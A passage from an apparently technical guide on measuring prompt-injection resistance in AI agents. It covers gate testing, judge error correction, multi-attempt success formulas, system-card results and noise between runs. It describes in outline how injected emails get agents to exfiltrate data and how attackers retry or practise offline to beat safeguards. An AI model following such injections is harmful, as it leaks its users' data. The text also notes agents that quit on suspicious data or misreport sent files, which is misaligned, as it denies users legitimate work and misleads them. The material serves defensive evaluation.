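The end-to-end rate can stay the same while the gate stops working. Suppose the company moves its office assistant to a new model that is better at ignoring injections, and in the same release a developer renames the field that holds the recipients' addresses. The gate's rule still checks the old field name, so it finds no outside address and lets everything through.

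| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions the model tried | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful actions the gate stopped | 80 | 0 |
| Harmful actions carried out | 20 | 20 |
| End-to-end blocked rate | 98% | 98% |
| Gate catch rate | 80% | 0% |

With at most one harmful action per attempt, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model tries something harmful, multiplied by the share of those actions that the gate misses. That is 2% for both version 1 (10% times 20%) and version 2 (2% times 100%), so a company that tracks only the end-to-end rate would release version 2 without noticing that its gate misses every harmful action. If the company later went back to the old model to save money, the model would try something harmful in 10% of attempts, nothing would stop it, and the blocked rate would drop to 90%.

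The gate catch rate would have exposed the faulty rule, but it can also drop when the gate hasn't changed. A new model might resist all the crude attacks and fall only for the subtle ones, which a classifier is also more likely to miss. And if a model rarely falls for any attack, there are too few harmful actions to judge the gate by. At the 0.09% success rate that Trajectory Labs measured for Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, 1,000 attempts would produce about one harmful action.

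### Testing the gate directly

The gate therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the model misbehaving. The company saves harmful tool calls from earlier runs, including runs with the gate off or with a weaker model, and sends them straight to the gate after each change. Each saved call needs its full arguments and the decision the gate should make. If the gate is a classifier, the saved call also needs whatever else the classifier reads, such as the user's messages. The collection should include harmless calls too, because otherwise a gate that blocks everything would pass.

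For the office assistant's rule, this test takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. It would have caught the renamed field if the saved calls used the new version's format. A recording with the old field name would have hidden the fault, because the old rule still handled that name correctly. One way to avoid this is to replace the model with a short script that makes the harmful call through the product's real software. The script also shows whether the call reaches the gate at all, which a test of the gate alone can't show.

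Dingeto and Leeney tested their gate this way. The gate is a classifier that reads the results of tool calls before the model does, so they gave it recorded results. It flagged 99.2% of 133 attacks from four services that they had left out of its training, and none of 110 harmless results. But Claude models had written both those attacks and the training attacks. The gate flagged 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

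A high score in a direct test doesn't show how well the whole system resists attacks. When Dingeto and Leeney replayed saved attacks against the complete agent with the gate on, about 11% still succeeded. These attacks were different from the 133 in the direct test, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but a company that had seen only the 99.2% score would have expected far fewer attacks to succeed.

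### Judging whether an attack worked

All these counts require a judge that can tell a successful attack from a failed one. The judge can be a program that inspects the environment's state, such as the outbox and files, after the run, or a language model that reads a record of the run.

A state check takes little compute, is repeatable, and can't be swayed by an injected instruction. If it looks for a random string from the price list in messages to outside addresses, it will almost never report a theft that didn't happen, but it can miss a real one if the assistant describes the prices in its own words and leaves out the string. Whoever writes the check also has to decide how closely the result must match the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports both strict and relaxed success on AgentDojo. Strict success requires the attacker's goal to be carried out with the right arguments,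 while relaxed success also includes harmful calls with wrong or incomplete arguments. If the assistant sends the price list to a mistyped address, the attack fails the strict test even though the assistant followed the injected instruction.

A language-model judge can recognise a paraphrased price list, or decide whether a reply to the manager endorses a fraudulent invoice, but these judges disagree with people and with one another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several with human verdicts on 596 answers from chat models. Three general-purpose language models found between 6% and 65% of the answers that people had labelled harmful. When they called an answer harmful, they were right 81% to 94% of the time. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false positive. The same answers would therefore give very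 different attack success rates depending on the judge.

These judgements were about whether text was harmful, which is a vaguer question than whether an email was sent. Agreement is better when the criteria are more concrete. In AgentRedBench, where the judge looks for a specific token, link or address, Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 re-judge 178 attempts that Claude Haiku 4.5 had already judged. The two models agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of them. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, Haiku had recorded a failed attack and GPT-5.4 a partial success. The success rate for this sample was 52% by Haiku's verdicts and 56% by GPT-5.4's. The two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that their verdicts are accurate.

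It is sensible to use a state check wherever achieving the attack's goal leaves a trace that a program can recognise, and to use the language model to judge the remaining attempts. People should then read a sample of the model's verdicts, including those on attempts it classified as harmless.

### When more judges looked again

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much a count can change when it is checked again. The study, first published in June 2026, used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit in which one model attacks another. It sent 7,826 harmful requests, disguised in various ways, to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Both were tested as plain chat models with no tools or gates, but scoring their responses raises much the same problem as scoring those of gated agents.

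During each attack, a fast scorer rated the target's answers so that the attacking model could adjust its next try. Three judge models from different companies then reviewed every answer the scorer had flagged as a success. An answer counted as a success only if at least two judges classified it as harmful. That left 1,620 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5.

In a later revision, Franco reports that one of the panel's three judges had confirmed 99–100% of the answers it saw, so a single vote from either of the others was enough to confirm an answer. The revised study uses five newer judges and requires four to agree. The counts fell to 1,315 and 620.

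The new panel's rejections also show how much the scorer alone would have overstated the attack success rate. In one type of attack on Opus 4.8, in which the attacking model rewrites its request after each refusal, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers, leaving 333 successes in 4,346 attempts, or 7.7%. The scorer must therefore have flagged about 2,150 attempts, which would have put the success rate at nearly 50%. For another type of attack, on the newer Fable 5.1 and with a different scorer, the panel confirmed 93.8% of the flagged answers. Testers therefore can't correct a scorer's count by subtracting a standard percentage.

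Franco kept every judge's vote, so we can see what other voting rules would have produced. The figures below cover the two types of attack that all three models faced.

| Harmful votes needed (out of five) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

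Opus 4.8's rate varies more than sevenfold depending on the voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks weakest if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 looks weakest if the rule requires three or more.

A panel like this can remove false alarms, but it can't recover successes that the scorer missed, because those are never passed to it. Franco therefore calls the rates lower bounds. That is right only if the panel confirms few harmless answers as successes, and nobody has checked many of its verdicts by hand. Franco read a small sample and found that about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened by refusing or sounding educational and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge that reads only the first few lines would get them wrong.

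Attack success rates depend on whether empty replies are included in the denominator. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%. Under the strongest search attack, Fable 5 looked much safer, with a success rate of 5.0% against 8.5% for Opus 4.8, but among the attempts that drew a reply, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco treats the empty replies as refusals. If they are, they are a real defence and should count as blocked, but any caused by technical faults should count as broken runs.

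### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can use a formula to estimate the true attack success rate. The formula requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes the judge labels as successes, and its specificity, which is the share of real failures it labels as failures.

Let *t* be the true success rate and *p* the rate the judge reports. The judge's reported successes come from two sources. It recognises some of the real successes, which make up sensitivity × *t* of all attempts. It also mistakes some failures for successes, and these make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*). So

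*p* = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

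If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% and reports a 3% success rate, the formula estimates the true rate as (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 ÷ 0.88, which is about 1.1%. In 1,000 attempts, that means about 11 real successes, of which the judge detects 10. It also wrongly flags about 20 of the other 989 attempts as successes. About two thirds of the reported successes are therefore false, even though the judge classifies 98% of failures correctly, because failures are so much more common than successes.

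The result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. At 99%, the same 3% would imply a true rate of 2.2%, and at 97% it would imply zero. Telling a specificity of 99% from one of 97% takes hundreds of hand-labelled failures. If the judge reports fewer successes than its false alarms alone should produce, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a different problem, sets such results to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one. The formula then divides by a number close to zero.

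State checks usually err in the other direction, by missing attacks that succeeded. With a specificity of essentially 100%, the formula reduces to *p* divided by the sensitivity. If the search for the random string finds 90% of thefts and the measured theft rate is 3%, the true rate is about 3.3%.

A reported rate of zero is the hardest to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had found. When such a judge reports no failures, the formula can't estimate how many there were, and doing so requires human labels. A security team whose judge has never reported a successful attack has the same problem. It should check that the judge can recognise one, which is easy to do by turning the gates off and letting a known attack through.

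A further difficulty in regression testing is that a judge's error rates can change when the agent does. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had language models judge whether coding agents had fixed software bugs, and compared the verdicts with the results of running the code. Correcting a new version's score with error rates measured on the old version raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. This is partly because the correction formula counts any change in the judge's behaviour as a change in the agent and then magnifies it.

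The same thing could happen to the office assistant. Suppose the new model resists attacks as well as the old one but quotes the hostile email when it refuses. The judge mistakes some of these refusals for successful attacks, so its specificity falls from 98% to 97%. The true success rate is still 1.1%, but the measured rate is now 4.0%, and the old correction only reduces it to 2.3%. The developers would look for a regression that didn't exist. Li recommends having people label a sample of current outputs from both versions.

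Retries make false alarms worse still, because the judge has more chances to be wrong when an attack gets many tries and one flagged answer counts as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a case in which an attack that draws many samples had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

### A system that blocks everything

Every blocked rate needs a benign completion rate beside it, meaning the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still finishes with its defences on. Without one, a useless system can look perfect, because an assistant that refuses every request has an end-to-end blocked rate of 100% and a gate that blocks every call has a catch rate of 100%. It also helps to give the completion rate with the defences off, since 60% is a small drop from 61% but a large one from 90%.

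Ending a run when an injection is detected can greatly reduce the number of user tasks an agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo with and without a detector that ends the run when it finds an injection in a tool result. Under attack, the agent completed 60.9% of its users' tasks without a defence and 32.0% with the detector. With a different defence, which repeats the user's request to the model, it completed 69.9%.

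A detector can flag harmless material more often than attacks. Dingeto and Leeney tried a publicly available detector from the company Protect AI on their recorded tool results, and it flagged 9.8% of the attacks and 13.6% of the harmless results.

Even without a gate, an agent can appear to resist attacks when it is only reluctant to act. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default system prompt, but the researchers found from the records that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out some detail. They switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act, so that the test would measure resistance to attacks rather than reluctance to do anything. Training can have a similar effect. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that hardened agents may learn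 to quit whenever data looks suspicious.

Testers should measure task completion both with and without attacks, because the two figures reveal different problems. A lost task is a false alarm when there is no attack, but under attack it may mean that the defence abandoned the user's request instead of working around the injection. An attack can also make the task impossible for any agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes an AgentDojo case in which the attack text replaces the contents of a bill that the user wants to pay.

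A finished task doesn't mean that the attack failed, either. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that a single AgentDojo run can achieve both the user's task and the attacker's goal. Dingeto and Leeney propose a joint score that credits the agent only when the attack fails and the legitimate task succeeds, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. The joint score is useful for comparing defences, but it can't replace the separate rates, because a drop could come from more successful attacks or more unfinished tasks.

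The choice of benign tasks matters as much as the choice of attacks. The office assistant's gate blocks only attachments to outside addresses, so if every test task is a summary for the manager, the gate will seem to block no legitimate work. But staff also send contracts to outside lawyers, and the gate blocks all of them. A fair test set includes legitimate tasks that look like attacks, about as often as employees ask for them.

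### Partial, serious and hidden successes

Some attacks succeed only partially. Dingeto and Leeney count these as successes in their main figures, including the 11.0% success rate for attacks on Haiku with the gate on. Counting only full successes, the rate was 6.7%. Either figure is defensible if it is clearly labeled. Recording partial successes separately is useful for regression testing, because an agent that starts to partially comply with an attack it used to ignore has become weaker, even if it hasn't leaked any data yet.

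Attacks also differ in how much damage they do. Moving someone's meeting is a nuisance, while leaking the price list could cost the company a contract. A tester can give each scenario a weight for severity and calculate

Weighted success rate = sum of (weight × successes) ÷ sum of (weight × valid attempts)

Suppose a test suite has 500 attempts to move a meeting, each with a weight of 1, and 500 attempts to steal the price list, each with a weight of 20. One version of the assistant moves 20 meetings and leaks nothing. The next moves 15 meetings and leaks the price list 5 times. Both have an unweighted attack success rate of 2%, but the weighted rate rises from 0.2% to 1.1%. If the price list had a weight of 5, the weighted rate would only double. Since the weights are a matter of judgement, the company should also report the plain count for each kind of harm.

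Severity sometimes depends on who asked. Anthropic's framework for jailbreaks of Fable 5 includes a category of high-risk dual-use activities, such as developing an exploit, which security professionals also carry out with permission. Anthropic says authorisation separates the legitimate cases from the harmful ones. The same applies on a smaller scale to the office assistant, since emailing the price list to an outside address is fine if the employee asked for it. A scenario's success test should therefore compare the action with the user's actual request.

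Finally, a judge that reads only the agent's last message will miss any theft that the message leaves out. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) made such concealment part of the attacker's goal, using a program to check the agent's actions and a language model to check its final answer. The agent may also wrongly report sending a file that the gate blocked. The verdict should therefore rest on the tool calls and the state of the environment. The final message is still worth scoring separately, because it determines whether the employee has any chance of noticing the theft that morning.

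## How does the result change when an attack is repeated?

The rates so far are for single attempts. An outsider whose first email fails can send another, so the company also needs to know the chance that at least one of ten or a hundred attempts gets the price list out.

### Two ways to try again

A tester can run the same attack text in the same scenario again, and the result may differ because the model's output varies from run to run. The tester can also try a different text in that scenario, such as a new version of the invoice email. The two methods can give very different results.

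Suppose the tester has ten versions of the invoice email, of which one always works on the assistant and nine never do. A single attempt with a randomly chosen version succeeds 10% of the time. If the tester runs that same version ten times, the chance of at least one success is still 10%, because a version that fails once will fail every time. If the tester runs each of the ten versions once, one is certain to succeed. A tester could report either 10% or 100% as the success rate within ten attempts.

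In practice, attacks are repeated both with the same text and with new texts. The same text repeats whenever a second employee's assistant reads the same email or one assistant rereads old mail. New texts take more work, but an attacker can have a language model write them.

Published figures include both repeats of the same attack and attempts with different attacks. CAISI reran identical attacks, and 25 repeats raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. AgentRedBench uses a newly written attack for each of up to five attempts. Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with each new model, use several test designs. In the browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker writes ten different texts for each scenario. The tests of coding and of graphical interfaces use Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan.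 Its 200 attempts per scenario are different attacks, and later ones can build on earlier ones.

The cards are less clear about whether repeated attempts in Gray Swan's benchmarks, which use attacks collected from human red-teamers, are different attacks or reruns of the same one. Anthropic defines the result as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within *k* attempts, which suggests different attacks. But it also says it repeats attempts because attack success is not deterministic, which is a reason to rerun the same attack.

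### The formula for many attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If every attempt has the same chance and no attempt affects another, the chance that two fail in a row is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance that *k* fail in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case, at least one attempt succeeds, so

Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

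If the outsider's emails each have a 2% chance of success, ten of them have an 18% chance of producing at least one theft, and a hundred have an 87% chance.

The formula can be far from the measured result, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against the model on an older Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic has since retired.

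| Attempts | Formula, with *p* = 4.7% | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

At ten attempts, the formula only slightly overestimates the share of attackers who succeed. At a hundred, it predicts that almost every attacker will succeed, but more than a third failed.

### Why the formula predicts too much

The formula assumes that *p* is the same in every scenario, but some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 9.4% of the time in one scenario and never in another, the average is 4.7%. After a hundred attempts at each, at least one attack has almost certainly succeeded in the first scenario and none has in the second, so the success rate across scenarios is about 50%, not the 99% that the formula gives for the average.

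The same error occurs whenever *p* varies between scenarios. For two attempts, the true chance that both fail is the average of (1 − *p*)² over all the scenarios, but the formula uses the square of the average of 1 − *p*, which is smaller by exactly the variance of *p*. The formula therefore underestimates how often the attacker fails. It still does so with more attempts, because the curve (1 − *p*)^*k* bends upwards, so its average over the scenarios is higher than its value at the average *p*.

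Variation between attacks also matters if the tester reruns the same one. In the example with ten versions of the email, the chance of success is 10% if the tester reruns one version and 100% if the tester tries every version once, but the formula gives 65% in both cases. An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones.

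The three reported figures for Opus 4.5 are close to what we would expect if each attack succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the rest. Under that assumption, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Three figures are not enough to prove that the scenarios divide this way, and the difference could also lie partly between attacks. But they do suggest that the model's weakness was concentrated, with some scenarios where persistent attackers would eventually succeed and others that resisted a hundred attempts.

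This affects what the developer should fix. Under the same assumption, the developer could halve the one-attempt rate to about 2.4% either by halving the success rate in every weak scenario or by fixing half of the weak scenarios completely. The first option barely changes the rate at a hundred attempts (62% instead of 63%), but the second cuts it to about 32%.

The 63% shows how the formula fails, but it probably isn't the success rate of indirect injection alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has two sets of results from this benchmark, one for indirect injection and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic republished the indirect results after correcting grading errors, and the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts was 16.5%.

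### Calculating the rate from the log

A tester who has already made many attempts in each scenario doesn't need to assume that *p* is constant. If a scenario had *n* attempts and *c* of them succeeded, the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The tester calculates this for each scenario and then averages the results, so easy and hard scenarios stay separate.

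Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a graphical-interface test in which Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All 15 successes came from the same scenario. Ten attempts picked at random from that scenario's 200 have a 55% chance of including a success. In the other thirteen scenarios the chance is zero, so the average across scenarios is 3.9%. With all 200 attempts, the average is one scenario in 14, or 7.1%. The simple formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* = 0.54% and *k* the number of attempts, would have given 5.2% for ten attempts and 66% for 200.

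This method works if the order of the attempts doesn't matter. If the attacker improves as it goes, a random sample of ten attempts will include some late, well-developed ones, so the sample will look more dangerous than the first ten.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

The table shows the test results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each cell gives the rate without safeguards and then with them.

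| Surface | Model | Attempts per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% / 9.7% | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% / 5.11% | 50.0% / 57.1% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% / 0.25% | 7.1% / 7.1% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 57.5% / 37.5% |
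| Coding | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 32.5% / 10.0% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% / 0.5% | 62.8% / 3.9% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% / 0% | 8.5% / 0% |

The last two columns have different denominators. For Opus 4.8 in coding, 7.03% is the share of all 8,000 attempts that succeeded, while 57.5% is the share of the 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded (23 scenarios). The cards for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 label the first figure "1 attempt", but the card for Opus 5 repeats the same 7.03% and defines it as the fraction of all attempts that succeeded. It is therefore an average over the whole series of attempts, and an attacker's first attempt may succeed less often.

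The two rates can rank models differently. In the coding test without safeguards, Anthropic found that 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against the older Opus 4.7, so a single attempt was three times as likely to work on the newer model. But 200 attempts broke 57.5% of the scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 60.0% for Opus 4.7, a difference of one scenario. A persistent attacker would therefore have found the two models about equally easy to break.

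Safeguards often help less against many attempts than against one. The safeguards on Opus 4.6's graphical interface nearly halved the share of attempts that succeeded, but attackers still broke more than half of the scenarios within 200 attempts. In a scenario with exactly these average rates, a single success would take about ten attempts instead of about six, and an attacker with 20 attempts would have an 87% chance of success, down from 98%. The safeguards did much better in the coding test of Opus 5, where they reduced the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40, presumably because they stopped almost every attempt in some of them.

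With safeguards on, the share of broken scenarios for Opus 4.8's graphical interface rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic explains that one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Because there are only 14 scenarios, that single success moved the rate by seven points.

### Why the browser results need more care

No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode's probe and classifier both on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork, the product it used for this test, never runs without safeguards, so the 3.70% figure describes a configuration that no user has. The figure still helps separate the model's resistance from the gate's.

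Auto mode accounts for most of the good results here. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, and auto mode reduced this to one success in 1,290. (The 0.5% in the table comes from the earlier card, which reports tests of different safeguards.) For Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. With auto mode on, a company would therefore see almost no difference between Opus 5 and models against which these attacks succeed about eight times as often without safeguards. However, professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and nothing in either card suggests that they were trying to get past auto mode.

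Anthropic also counts attempts in its browser tests differently from one card to the next. For Opus 4.6 and 4.8, it counted only the injections the model viewed, since some models never reached the page with the attack. For Opus 5, it chose environments in which the model always sees the attack.

The table does not show that browsing is inherently riskier than coding, because the two tests used different attackers and entirely different scenarios. People devised the browser attacks, while a program trained on older models generated the coding attacks. Changing the attacker alone can make a large difference. Opus 4.6 recorded no successful attacks in its coding test, even after 200 attempts per scenario, and Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for the next cards. Anthropic warns against comparing results from before and after that change.

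Comparing models is more reliable on the same surface, but the ranking changes from one surface to another. In coding, Mythos 5 was slightly more resistant than Opus 5 (0.45% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.56%). In the browser without safeguards, it was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5. A company that chose a model for its office assistant by the coding score might get one that is more vulnerable when reading web pages.

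With extended thinking turned off, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding rose from 7.03% to 17.44%, and attacks succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

### Results on the newer Gray Swan benchmark

The replacement for the retired benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports the following results.

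| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

These are the probabilities that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts. The formula overestimates them for all three models, most of all for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weaknesses are probably concentrated in relatively few scenarios or attacks. Anthropic points out that one attempt against Sol was more likely to work than fifteen against Opus 5. It has an obvious interest in that comparison, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards and the other companies' models with any safeguards their customers get.

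Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. In separate tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which matters if the attacker is the user. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, largely matches Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On the Gray Swan benchmark, it is less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining vulnerability is in graphical interfaces.

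### When one attempt matters and when many do

The one-attempt rate, *p*, matters most when an attacker spreads a single text widely and doesn't care which agents obey it. Each agent sees only one attempt, so the expected number of victims is the number of agents that read the text multiplied by *p*. If 10,000 assistants read a hostile web page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 will obey.

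The many-attempt rate matters when an attacker wants something from a particular company. An attacker who wants its price list needs only one success and can send each email for almost nothing. If every attempt required posting a letter for someone to scan or paying for an account, the attacker would make far fewer attempts, and a rate after 200 of them would overstate the danger.

An attacker may also be able to practise elsewhere. If the office assistant is a commercial product, anyone can open an account, fill a mailbox with invented mail, try thousands of attacks that the company will never see, and then send the company only the best one. In the example with ten versions of the email, the best version works first time, although the average success rate is 10%. A tester of a widely available product should therefore report the success rate of the strongest attack as well as the average.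 A company's own gate makes practice harder, because an outsider doesn't have a copy of its rules.

Anthropic considers its many-attempt tests harsher than reality because real attackers usually don't know exactly what defenses they face, and because repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. The second reason applies only at companies where someone reviews the blocked attempts.

### Attempts that raise an alarm

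The two versions of the office assistant with the same 98% blocked rate show how much alerts can matter. The gate in version 1 blocked a harmful action in 8% of attempts, while the gate in version 2 was broken and blocked nothing.

Suppose the company gets an alert whenever the gate blocks a harmful action, and locks the attacker out at the first one. In version 1, each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, an 8% chance of raising an alert, and a 90% chance of doing neither. After an attempt that does neither, the attacker can simply try again. The outcome therefore depends on which comes first, a success or an alert. In general,

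Chance that the attacker ever succeeds = *p* ÷ (*p* + *a*)

where *a* is the chance that an attempt raises an alert. For version 1, this is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. In version 2 there are no alerts, so the attacker can keep going, with an 87% chance of success within a hundred attempts and more than 99% within 300.

When the model ignores an attack, the attacker loses nothing and the company doesn't learn of the attempt, unless an input filter or a probe also flags the text. The company has a chance to respond if the gate blocks an action.

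The company has to respond quickly, though. If it waits for three alerts before locking the attacker out, the attacker fails only if the first three attempts are all blocked. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the attacker's chance of success rises from 20% to 49%. Locking out only the sender's address may achieve very little, because the attacker can use another. It is more useful to have someone read the email that triggered the alert and search for others like it.

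Rate limits restrict the number of attempts but don't detect them. If the assistant reads at most five messages a day from unknown senders, an attacker with a 2% chance per message has about a 10% chance of success on the first day and an 87% chance over 20 working days. The limit mostly gives the company time to react, which helps little unless something has raised an alert.

False alarms limit how strict the company can be. Anthropic found that auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If an office's assistants made 10,000 tool calls a day that the classifier had to check, it would raise about 40 false alerts. A security team could easily miss a real one among them, and an automatic lockout at the first alert would regularly cut off customers and suppliers. The calculation for version 1 holds only if the company can tell a real attack from these false alarms before the next email arrives.

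## How can a regression be told from chance?

Suppose the company has a suite of 600 attacks on its office assistant, 20 in each of 30 scenarios, and 12 of them succeed. A developer edits the system prompt, the company runs the suite again, and 24 succeed. The attack success rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but a second run of the old version might not have given exactly 12 successes. Before anyone undoes the edit, the company needs to know how much the count varies between runs of the same version.

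### Why an unchanged agent gets different scores

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems in each of twelve setups. Within a single setup, the scores of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier.

The variation comes from small differences early in a run that grow as the agent works. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens. The agent then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run it looked in one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the problem. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that three runs of one agent on a single office-software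 task, from an identical starting state, scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

The machines that run the test also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model scored 6 points higher on the same coding tasks with unlimited memory and processing power than with tight limits. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, but didn't measure this effect. The cause is probably that its servers respond more slowly when they are busy. In an attack suite, a slow server could make a run hit its time limit before the price list goes out.

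Results can also vary for two reasons outside the company's software. The provider may change a hosted model without notice, and a language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same record. The tester can easily measure the judge's variation by having it score the same saved logs twice.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against testing at temperature zero to reduce noise, because this changes the agent being measured. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. The test should therefore run at the same temperature as the staff's assistant.

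### Running a version against itself

The most direct way to measure the noise is to run the suite repeatedly on an unchanged version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check, which it calls a null test, on two samples from the same model.

Suppose the company runs the old version of its assistant ten times and gets 12, 9, 14, 11, 16, 12, 8, 13, 12 and 13 successes. The average is 12 and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 2.3. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or about 3.3. A rise from 12 to 16 is therefore unremarkable, but a rise from 12 to 24 is more than three and a half times that standard deviation.

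If all 600 attacks had the same 2% chance of success, the standard deviation of the counts would be higher, at 3.4. The counts vary less because most attacks in a real suite never work and a few nearly always do, so the variation comes from the attacks that work sometimes.

Similar totals can also hide different behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that steady scores over repeated runs may only show that the scoring is stable, since an agent can reach the same score by quite different routes. Different attacks may have succeeded in two runs with 12 successes each, so the company should keep the result of each attack as well as the total.

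The ten runs should be spread over several days, as Anthropic recommends for public benchmarks, to include busy and quiet hours. To compare two versions, the company should alternate between them over the same period. Otherwise, a change to the hosted model between Monday's run and Thursday's would look like an effect of the developer's edit. Alternating won't reveal a provider's update that weakens both versions equally, so the company also needs to compare today's results with last month's.

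### What a single rate can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of cases. For an attack success rate, the Wilson interval works well even when successes are rare. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are
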